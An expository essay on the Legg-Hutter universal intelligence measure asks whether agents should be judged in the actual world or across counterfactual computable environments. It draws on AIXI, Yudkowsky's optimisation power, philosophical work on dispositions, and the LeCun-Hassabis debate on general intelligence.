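# Should universal intelligence be judged in the actual universe or across counterfactual environments?

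## Universal intelligence and the question of which environments count

Universal intelligence, also called the Legg-Hutter score, is a mathematical measure of how intelligent an agent is. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed the measure in the mid-2000s at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Switzerland. It is a weighted average of how well the agent would do in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and the simplest environments count most. Researchers still use it as a reference point. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of superintelligence on the score. Legg and Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind, are among the paper's co-authors.

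Any real agent faces only one of these environments, and the rest are counterfactual. Critics say the measure fails to measure intelligence because an agent can get a low score and still outperform every rival in the actual world. Evaluating that objection requires a fairly exact understanding of what goes into the average.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began by looking for what ten expert definitions of human intelligence had in common. The definitions describe an individual who interacts with an environment and tries to succeed at something in it. Many also stress learning, which matters only if the individual does not know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

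To turn the sentence into a formula, they needed an exact counterpart for each of its terms. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Neither definition depends on inner workings, so π could be a chess program or a person pushing buttons.

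The goal has no symbol of its own because it is part of the environment. Legg and Hutter took this idea from animal training, where a trainer can't explain the task to a dog but can guide it by giving treats for the right behaviour. Two worlds with the same physics but different rewards therefore count as two environments.

Their own example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before the coins settle, how many will show heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the game repeats. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so a player who always guesses one does best and wins half the rounds. With loaded coins, it may be better to guess none or two, and an intelligent player would notice the bias after some rounds and switch.

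Success in an environment must also be measured by a single number. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 0.95, an agent effectively looks about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this method because, for any such horizon, some task requires a longer one. They instead allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π,μ), is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

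The coin game fits this rule if the prize shrinks, say to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing one head then has a value of 0.5 with fair coins, but 0 with coins that always land heads. A more flexible player guesses one head in the first round and afterwards guesses whatever number of heads the first round showed. This player's value is about 0.44 with fair coins, and 0.5 both with coins that always land heads and with coins that always land tails. Some fixed guess does better in each of the three games, but no fixed guess does well in all of them. Averaged equally over the games, the flexible player's value is 0.48, against 0.42 for the best fixed guess. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) accept that, under their approach, an intelligent agent may not be the best possible one in any specific environment.

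Legg and Hutter wanted the "wide range" of environments to be as large as was workable, so they included every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, because a very short program can state the odds of a series of fair coin tosses even though no program can predict the results. Legg and Hutter also argue that the restriction excludes little, since no known law of physics falls outside it. If they are right, the actual universe, with some way of rewarding the agent added, is one of the infinitely many environments in the collection.

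### Why simple environments count for more

An agent's scores can be averaged equally over three coin games, but not over infinitely many environments. If every environment gets the same positive weight, the weights add up to infinity, and if every environment gets zero weight, every agent scores zero. Weights with a finite total must approach zero as the list of environments goes on, so someone has to decide which environments get more weight.

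Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to decide which environments count. An agent does not know which environment it is in, and at any moment many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Intelligence tests pose the same problem. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, examiners mark 10 as correct and 58 as wrong, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter reason that if using the razor is part of being intelligent, a measure of intelligence should reward agents for using it, at least on average.

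"On average" matters here because Occam's razor sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the 13th note any sensible player would say yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter attribute that to "dumb luck" and hold that yes was still the intelligent answer. A measure that agrees with them must also count versions of the game without the shooting, and give them more weight, because a game in which yes always wins the note is simpler to describe than one with a special rule for the 13th.

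Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to the complexity of the environment, not to the difficulty of doing well in it. A very complex environment therefore gets a small weight even if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

Other researchers have objected to both the weights and the sum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a more basic assumption, that performances in very different environments are comparable and can be combined into a single total.

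### The formula

Weighting environments by simplicity requires a definition of "simple". Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long irregular string usually has high complexity because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes its probabilities.

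Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to name a reference machine, the universal computer on which program length is measured. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the reference machine adds at most the length of the translator to K, and this limit is the same for every string. Legg and Hutter concede that the change can still reverse the order of two agents.

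An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(-K), so each additional bit of program length halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior. To keep the weights from adding up to more than 1, Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. An environment of 10 bits gets a weight of about one thousandth. An environment of 100 bits, whose program is about as long as a dozen typed characters, gets a weight roughly 10²⁷ times smaller.

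The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum of its values over all environments in the collection, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) V(π,μ)

One can also read Υ as the reward an agent should expect if someone drew its environment by lot, with the universal prior setting the odds. (The odds may add up to less than 1, in which case the agent gets nothing from the remaining chance.)

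Some agents can be ranked without much calculation. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. IBM's Deep Blue has a very high value in chess, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, picks the best one so far nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. They are much less sure how humans would rank. A human should do well in very simple environments, but the brain is quite specialised for the information that human senses deliver, and they leave open whether some learning algorithms would score higher.

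Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this because they distinguish defining intelligence from testing for it. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and although no set of tests can confirm that a given sequence qualifies, it would be a mistake to redefine randomness as passing the tests. A practical test of intelligence could run an agent through a large sample of environments, replacing K with a computable substitute that also takes account of running time.

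AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, predates Υ. Hutter (2003) built it from decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(-ℓ), and discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed. It then calculates each action's average future reward across the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way, and takes the action with the highest average. No agent scores higher than AIXI on the same reference machine. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and it is not part of any of the computable worlds it reasons about. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI gets the highest average reward under the universal prior, but not the highest reward in every environment. It also starts with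 almost no knowledge. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and remarks that without a teacher it would at first just run out of battery.

### Two agents and three environments

To see what the average can hide, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents have the following values in them.

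| Environment | Weight | Value of agent A | Value of agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Third (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.328 | 0.206 |

A is clearly more intelligent than B by the formula. A's advantage in the first two environments is worth 0.15 after weighting, while B's much larger advantage in the third is worth only about 0.03. B would overtake A only if the third environment's weight were above 1/6, more than five times its current value.

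Now suppose the third environment is the real one. B earns 1.0 there and A earns 0.1. A will not make up the difference later by learning, because the value already includes everything an agent earns from the first step onwards, including any gains from experience. The table has not changed, so A still has the higher Υ.

B may be more general than a single-purpose machine like Deep Blue. An environment in this framework can be as small as a game of tic-tac-toe or as large as a universe. If the third environment is a whole world, B may have to master thousands of different tasks to collect its full reward. B does not succeed in the other two worlds, but in this case they do not exist.

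AIXI can be in A's position. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) points out that some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with considerable knowledge of it. He would not advise anyone to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, although Google's car system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, but they list among the possible criticisms that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems meant to be useful in our own.

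Both sides can accept every number in the table, including the tenfold gap in the third row. They can also agree on which agent to use if the third environment is known to be the real one. They disagree about what "intelligent" should mean, and so about whether A or B is more intelligent.

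## What it means to judge an agent by the actual universe

An agent can do well in the actual universe in at least four senses, and the objection to universal intelligence depends on which one is meant. To define them, let μ* be the actual environment, meaning the real world with the agent's real starting position and real goal.

The simplest sense is the actual outcome. An agent does well if it ends up with a high total reward, whatever the odds were.

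One can also judge an agent by its expected outcome under the world's true chances, which is V(π,μ*), the agent's value in the actual environment. If an agent stakes everything on one toss of a fair coin, its actual outcome is 1 or 0, but its expected outcome is 0.5 however the coin lands. The values of agents A and B were expected outcomes in this sense.

In a broader sense, judging an agent by the actual universe means judging it from many starting positions in this world. The laws of nature and the goal stay fixed, but the agent might begin in a different city, against a different opponent or with less money. If μ(s) is the actual world with starting position s, and w(s) is the weight someone gives to that position, the score is Σ w(s) V(π,μ(s)).

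An agent can also be judged on many goals. It always starts from its real starting point, but it might be rewarded for curing a disease, winning an election or growing tomatoes. Its score is the weighted sum Σ w(g) V(π,μ(g)), where μ(g) is the actual world with goal g.

The actual outcome is the only measure that depends entirely on what happens. An expected outcome also depends on the side of the coin that didn't come up. A score over starting positions depends on positions the agent never occupied, and a score over goals depends on rewards that nobody offered. Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment, so in their framework our world with a different goal is a counterfactual environment. Critics who reject every appeal to things that don't happen can therefore use only the actual outcome. Anyone who accepts one of the other senses has to explain why counterfactuals about this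 world are acceptable but those about other worlds are not.

If the laws of nature are deterministic, every true chance is 0 or 1, and the expected outcome is the same as the actual one. One could replace true chances with success rates over situations that actually occur, but then someone has to decide which situations to group together.

### Three agents that should not count as highly intelligent

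Suppose someone pays $2 for a ticket in a lottery with about 14 million equally likely draws and a $10 million jackpot. The ticket returns about 71 cents on average, but this one wins. Buying it was a brilliant move judged by the actual outcome, but a bad one judged by the true chances, at least if the draw was really random. The buyer would lose the $2 from most other starting positions, such as the same shop a week later, and a ticket is also a poor means to most other goals.

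A person of average ability who has inherited a billion dollars will probably achieve more than a brilliant person with no money, so the heir looks superior both in the actual outcome and in expectation. Varying the goal doesn't correct this, because money is useful for nearly any goal. Varying the starting position corrects it only if the heir lacks the fortune in some of those positions.

The third agent makes the same 20 turns whatever it observes, and these turns happen to lead out of the maze it is in. Nothing here is random, so the agent gets full marks for its expected outcome as well as its actual one. But the agent would walk into a wall if someone moved the entrance by one corridor, and it would still head for the exit if someone asked it to fetch a cup from the centre.

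Legg and Hutter's player who survives by saying "no" to the 13th note is like the agent in the maze, because "no" is the better answer in that one environment.

The table shows when each agent would wrongly count as highly intelligent.

| What counts | Lottery winner | Billionaire of average ability | Agent hard-wired for one maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected outcome under true chances | Only if the draw was not really random | Yes | Yes |
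| Many starting positions | No | Only if the fortune is there in every position | No |
| Many goals | Only if the draw was not really random | Yes | No |

Varying the starting position therefore does best, provided that the positions differ in wealth. It isn't enough by itself, though. A chess program that can win from any reasonable position passes this test and still can't do anything except play chess. To exclude it, one has to vary the goals too. (A giant look-up table with a good move for every starting position and every goal would still pass.)

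An actual-universe criterion that handles all these cases is a weighted sum over many situations, most of which never arise. It has the same form as Υ but uses a much smaller set of environments, and someone still has to choose the weights.

### Does wealth count as intelligence?

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they repeated in a separate collection of 71 definitions of intelligence. Wealth is an awkward case for this definition because money does help people achieve their goals. The online forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that, by this definition, a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's intelligence, as would physical strength, friends in high places, good looks or charisma.

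Another user disagreed, arguing that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, and that an agent can't carry the money from one environment to the next. An agent brings only its way of reasoning to every environment. In this user's view, the objector confused power, the ability to achieve goals in one fixed environment, with the ability to get high reward in many different ones.

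The first writer replied that a wide range need not be the widest possible. A billion dollars would have helped anyone in any job and any country between 1900 and 2020, even if it would have been useless before about 1700. Knowing when each US president was born and died, which people normally treat as part of intelligence, helps with far fewer goals. Charisma and strength also seem to belong to the person, not the surroundings. The second writer answered that the Legg-Hutter measure evaluates algorithms. One algorithm can be more charismatic than another, because it has built-in social skills or learns them quickly, but it can't be physically stronger.

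The first writer is right about the informal wording. "An agent's ability" could refer to a rule for choosing actions or to a whole person, including their muscles and bank account. A reader who sees the wording only in the collection of definitions has no reason to rule out the second reading.

The second user is right that in Legg and Hutter's formula, money can't be part of the agent, π, so it has to be part of the environment, μ. If an environment gives a fortune to one agent, it gives the same fortune to every agent tested in it. The heir's way of making decisions is then compared with that of a brilliant person who has also just received a billion dollars, and it comes out as average. The second user conceded that the boundary between agent and environment becomes less clear once the agent is itself part of the world.

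This solution works because the formula separates the agent from its circumstances, not because it uses many environments. A supporter of the actual-universe criterion can also separate the two by comparing V(π,μ*) for different rules in the same position. This requires one more counterfactual, since the brilliant person does not actually have the money.

The post also suggested that intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, while wealth mostly helps with carrying them out. Someone who wants to prevent human extinction but has a bad plan might drop it after learning more, whereas a billion dollars might only help them pursue it faster. This seems a fair description of the difference, but applying it requires looking at how an agent succeeded. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the opposite approach.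 It identifies intelligence with performance that an outsider can measure, because people usually want to know how well an AI will perform.

### Steering the future into a small target

MIRI's working definition came from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made the most detailed attempt to define intelligence by its effect on the actual world. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) described a powerful mind as one that steers reality towards the outcomes it prefers. A person playing Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky took this combination as the sign of what he called an optimisation process.

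In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he explained how to put a number on the steering. One needs the agent's order of preference and a list of possible outcomes. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good for the agent as the one it achieved, and compares them with the total:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

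If the agent gets its favourite of 1,024 possible outcomes, its result is in the best 1 in 1,024, and its power is 10 bits. If it gets its fourth favourite, four outcomes are at least as good, and its power is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the result, so at 20 bits that fraction is about one in a million.

Counting outcomes works only if they are all equally likely without optimisation. Otherwise, each outcome needs its own probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of Yudkowsky's proposal and some alternatives, takes these probabilities from a default distribution, which might describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. Two bits of optimisation then means that the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent did was 1/4.

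A commenter on the review argued that choosing the default is most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco scores few bits in Berkeley and many in the desert. Yudkowsky's measure therefore needs an estimate of how likely the taco was to turn up anyway, which means it depends on counterfactual events even when it scores a single actual one.

By this measure the lottery winner looks impressive, because the jackpot is one draw in about 14 million, or nearly 24 bits. The review's remedy is to average over an action's possible outcomes. If every losing draw counts as equally bad, buying the ticket has an expected optimisation power of less than two millionths of a bit.

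Yudkowsky's own remedies go further, and one concerns what the agent wants. Robin Hanson, an economist who often debated with him, pointed out that one can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. Yudkowsky replied that a goal must help an observer to predict what will happen. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he proposed giving a very low probability to overcomplicated goals, such as a lottery "wanting" six particular numbers to win on a particular date. He thus uses Occam's razor too, but applies it to guesses about an agent's goal rather than to the worlds used to test the agent.

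A low probability for strange goals doesn't deal with the human winner, whose goal of getting rich was ordinary. That case needs Yudkowsky's further requirement that an optimiser reach its goal from a range of starting conditions. Without it, he wrote in the comments on *Optimization*, there is no point in saying that a system has a goal at all. One might as well describe a single chain of causes that would have led somewhere else after any disturbance, and that description fits the agent in the maze.

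The remaining requirement is breadth. Yudkowsky regarded Deep Blue as a more powerful optimiser than Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated, but only at chess. He therefore reserved the word "intelligence" for "efficient cross-domain optimization". He did not say how many domains an agent must master or how much each should count. MIRI suggested in a footnote that a more precise version could use a standard distribution of goals and environments, with a penalty for using resources. The weights could favour what matters to people, so that success in our solar system counts more than success inside a black hole. This version is an ensemble criterion, because it judges an agent across a collection of environments that someone has chosen for their relevance to us.

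In the discussion of *Optimization*, Legg objected that a small target isn't always hard to find. A very simple method will find a tiny target in an enormous space if every step towards it brings a visible improvement, while a larger target can be almost impossible to find if the space around it is misleading.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of producing ten million bits without ever switching between 0 and 1. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a program that prints zeros exerts 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. A ten-million-bit audio file of a pleasant song is much harder to produce, but it scores lower because many more strings encode pleasant songs.

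Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only to someone who has already seen the short solution. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher who guesses blindly and learns only whether each guess passed. He wanted to distinguish how hard a problem feels, how much power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence goes into solving it. His reply is consistent, but by making it he concedes that a large number of bits in one task is no evidence of intelligence. Judging intelligence then depends almost entirely on breadth and efficiency, for which he gave no formula.

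### Dividing by the resources used

Hanson's first question about optimisation power was how it differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky's answer in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) was to divide optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system. A billionaire who spends a fortune to achieve a goal then scores lower than someone who achieves it with a phone call.

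Division also helps avoid the opposite mistake of denying intelligence to an agent because it is helpless. One commenter on *Optimization* complained that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man becomes much less intelligent when surgeons amputate his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses power but not intelligence. If he still gets what he wants without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

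The reply works less well for a mind that cannot act. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a vast intelligence on a computer with plenty of sensors but no means of affecting the outside world. Its optimisation power is zero, and dividing that by any amount of resources still gives zero. The expected outcome in the actual environment doesn't reveal its intelligence either, because every agent in that position would score the same. Recognising this mind as intelligent requires asking what it would do with an internet connection or a robot arm.

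Knowledge is harder to classify than money or limbs. In another comment on the same essay, someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve far more than Einstein, only because he can think of an action that does not occur to Einstein. Spending the money uses up resources, so dividing by resources used lowers his score for whatever he buys. But getting the fortune by typing a password is extraordinarily efficient. Giving everyone the same circumstances doesn't remove the advantage either, because the password is in his head and so is part of π.

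Υ works better in this case because the password is useless in almost every computable environment, and the few in which it works have very little weight. But the same is true of nearly everything people know about the actual world, including much that they would count as intelligence. Yudkowsky's alternative, dividing by earlier optimisation, may be the best answer here because someone else did the work of finding the password, but nobody has a practical way to measure that work.

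Hanson objected more generally that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and he recommended what economists call a production function. This describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. It therefore shows how much more the system would produce with a little more of one of them. A single ratio can't show that, because output rarely grows in proportion to input.

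Blind search shows the difficulty with measuring intelligence by bits per try. A searcher that tries about a thousand random options and keeps the best one can expect about 10 bits. With a million tries, it can expect about 20. The method is the same, but the number of bits per try has fallen roughly 500-fold. By this measure, the searcher became about 500 times less intelligent when it received more time.

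Yudkowsky largely accepted the point. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he called division "a very naive method" and gave his own counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed.

Yudkowsky was not convinced that economics could do better. Hanson's rates of change also divide output by resources, only in smaller steps. Economists can add up unlike things by using market prices, but people have to set those prices, and stupid investors will set them badly. Prices are also no help in measuring the intelligence of the whole economy. Much of what a mind produces is hard to count, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Yudkowsky wanted a method that an observer could apply without knowing in advance what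 the system valued, and he asked Hanson or any other economist to supply one.

In the meantime he was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This avoids the false precision of the ratio but leaves many pairs unranked. For example, one chess program may be stronger with a second per move and another with an hour. Υ ranks every pair once someone has chosen a reference machine, but it does so by ignoring resources.

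Comparisons at equal resources are also hard to carry out. Yudkowsky's main example was natural selection, which has produced butterflies that no engineer can yet build. He considered it less intelligent than human engineers because they would do overwhelmingly better if they had its 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He may well be right, but no engineer in the actual universe has had that much time or that many experiments.

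## Reasons to count environments that do not exist

Judgements of ability often rest on counterfactual questions, such as what engineers would do with billions of years. Legg and Hutter's measure goes much further, because it counts every environment that a computer could simulate, and most of those resemble nothing on Earth. Four arguments for such a wide range concern what kind of property intelligence is, how to tell learning from built-in answers, whether a test made for Earth would favour humans, and how much evaluators know about the world they are in.

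### Intelligence as a disposition

A glass is fragile even if no one ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, and intelligence seems to be one too. People don't become stupid when they fall asleep, and a mind that can sense but not act may be brilliant although it achieves nothing. If intelligence consists in what an agent would do, and some of the circumstances that would reveal it never occur, then a criterion limited to the actual universe leaves out part of intelligence.

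One imagined circumstance isn't enough to establish a disposition either. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008), the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman discuss a sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile, although it would break if it landed on one weak spot at one particular angle. They propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The ensemble criterion has much the same form.

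A critic can accept all this and still reject most of the environments that Υ counts. David Lewis held in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if they are governed by the same laws of nature. The condition matters because a glass might bounce under different physics, and nobody would call it sturdy for that reason. If intelligence must also be judged only in environments that obey our laws, nearly all of Legg and Hutter's environments are excluded.

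Supporters can reply that the agent need not leave our universe. An environment in this framework is only a source of observations and rewards, so engineers could simulate different physics on an ordinary computer and connect the agent to it. People who play video games already learn to move through spaces that could not exist. The agent's disposition to act a certain way in the simulation is a property it has in our universe, under our laws. This reply works in principle for every computable environment, although many simulations would need more memory or time than our universe can supply.

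The analogy with fragility doesn't show that an agent's dispositions in nonexistent environments matter to its intelligence. A glass is also disposed to ring when someone taps it, but ringing isn't part of fragility. How an agent would behave in a universe with different physics could be just as irrelevant to its intelligence.

### Learning and built-in answers

Because psychologists emphasize learning, Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that the agent cannot fully anticipate. In one fixed and predictable environment, a ready-made list of actions can do at least as well as any learner. A score in that environment can't show whether the agent learned anything, so a test of intelligence has to include other environments.

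Suppose the agent hard-wired for one maze faces 20 turns, each a choice between left and right. An explorer that doesn't know the route picks a side at random at each turn, and if it meets a dead end, it steps back and takes the other side. It makes ten wrong turns on average. The hard-wired agent makes none, so it does better in the actual maze. But there are 2²⁰ mazes of this design, or about a million, and the explorer gets through all of them while the hard-wired agent gets through only one. The agents differ in this way even if nobody ever builds the other mazes.

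Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They also mention a program that can get a respectable IQ score. Such a program could be a bundle of special methods for shapes, number series and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else. Testers can assume that a person is not such a bundle, but they can't assume this about a computer.

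Legg and Hutter also identify intelligence with adapting as quickly as the problem allows. If an agent solves a hard problem immediately, they credit experience rather than intelligence. Finding the solution eventually may not take much intelligence either, because the agent could try a vast number of options.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for this line of reasoning. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by typed conversation. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and returns the next line. Block thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the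 programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

Asking more questions doesn't expose the machine, because the table also holds answers to questions nobody asks. Υ has the same problem, because an agent π is a rule from histories to actions, and a table can contain such a rule for any fixed number of steps. A learner and a table of all the learner's responses are then the same π, so they have the same Υ.

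Legg and Hutter accept this result. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and do not care whether good performance comes from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They respond similarly to John Searle, a philosopher who imagined a man answering Chinese messages by following rules without understanding the language. If understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already measures the improvement, and if it never does, they regard it as irrelevant to their purpose.

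A wide test excludes any lookup table of memorised answers that someone could actually build. If an agent can receive one of two signals at each step, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible histories after 300 steps. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In a single predictable environment, an agent could get through the same 300 steps with a memorised list of 300 actions.

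This doesn't answer Block, who was attacking a definition and needed only a machine that was possible in principle. The computer scientist David Dowe suggested excluding the table by requiring an agent to have a compressed representation of its subject. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The actual-universe criterion doesn't answer Block either, since it gives full credit to a table that succeeds in the actual universe.

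The argument from learning is a strong objection to testing an agent in only one environment, but it doesn't show how wide the range of environments must be. Engineers could build a million mazes on Earth, and chess players could invent new rules, so Legg and Hutter need another argument to justify counting worlds unlike ours.

### Are humans general or specialised?

Part of Legg and Hutter's case is fairness. They want one scale for people, animals and machines, but the tests that people design tend to suit human senses and interests, whereas rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. The Turing test is even less fair, because a machine may have to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass. They based their measure on computation because they regard it as a fundamental concept that doesn't belong to any culture or species. Chen (2026), in *On the universal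 definition of intelligence*, also calls existing definitions anthropocentric and unsuitable for comparing humans with AI.

An Earth-bound measure need not favour humans, though. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The bias comes mainly from choosing human goals, and an evaluator could choose other goals while still using only environments on Earth. Υ also depends on a choice by the evaluator, who has to pick a reference machine.

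It is also unclear how specialised humans are. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He thinks humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. He had made the same argument in a lecture covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, where he added that the only problems people can imagine are the ones they can imagine.

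Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In the explanation quoted by The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

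LeCun answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which he co-authored. He and his colleagues deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and they understand Hassabis's general intelligence as adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither because, even if brains resemble universal computers, limits on memory, time and attention confine people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who they say is good at chess only by human standards.

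Hassabis's criterion is too easy to satisfy. With unlimited time and memory, even a program that blindly tries everything can solve a great many problems, which is why Legg and Hutter emphasise speed. LeCun's argument, however, relies on counting all tasks equally. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tasks that turn 20 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a table of about a million answers. No human could master more than a tiny fraction of them. Υ gives each of these irregular tasks a minute weight and simple tasks far more, so humans could fail at nearly every possible task and still rank fairly high, though Legg and Hutter left open whether they do.

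Goldfeder and colleagues object that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. They also argue that an agent that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ because their environments have unequal weights. The same reply weakens the energy argument. Since the weights have a finite total, some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of it, and an agent that ignores the rest can lose at most the remaining 1%. That finite set may still be far more than a real machine could handle. Legg and Hutter concede that if some theorem limited the score of every computable agent, their definition might be too broad. An unattainable maximum is a more serious fault in a goal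 for AI research, which Goldfeder and colleagues are looking for, than in a scale for measuring intelligence.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They specify useful tasks to exclude a potentially infinite number of pointless ones, but leave it to others to define usefulness. Like Legg and Hutter, they want to look beyond human abilities, but they include only tasks that matter to someone.

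### Not knowing which world is real

Someone choosing between agents A and B from the table of three environments may not know which environment is real, and so can't look up each agent's value in the actual world. The best available method is to weight each environment by how likely it is to be real, which means counting some that do not exist. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's own position in much the same way.

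But evaluators have made many more observations than a newly started agent. Suppose their evidence is ten times as probable in the third environment as in either of the other two. They should then multiply the third environment's weight by ten. This makes B's advantage there worth about 0.28, while A's advantage in the other two is still worth 0.15, so B is the better choice. Υ uses none of the evidence humans have about the actual universe, which is far stronger than ten to one.

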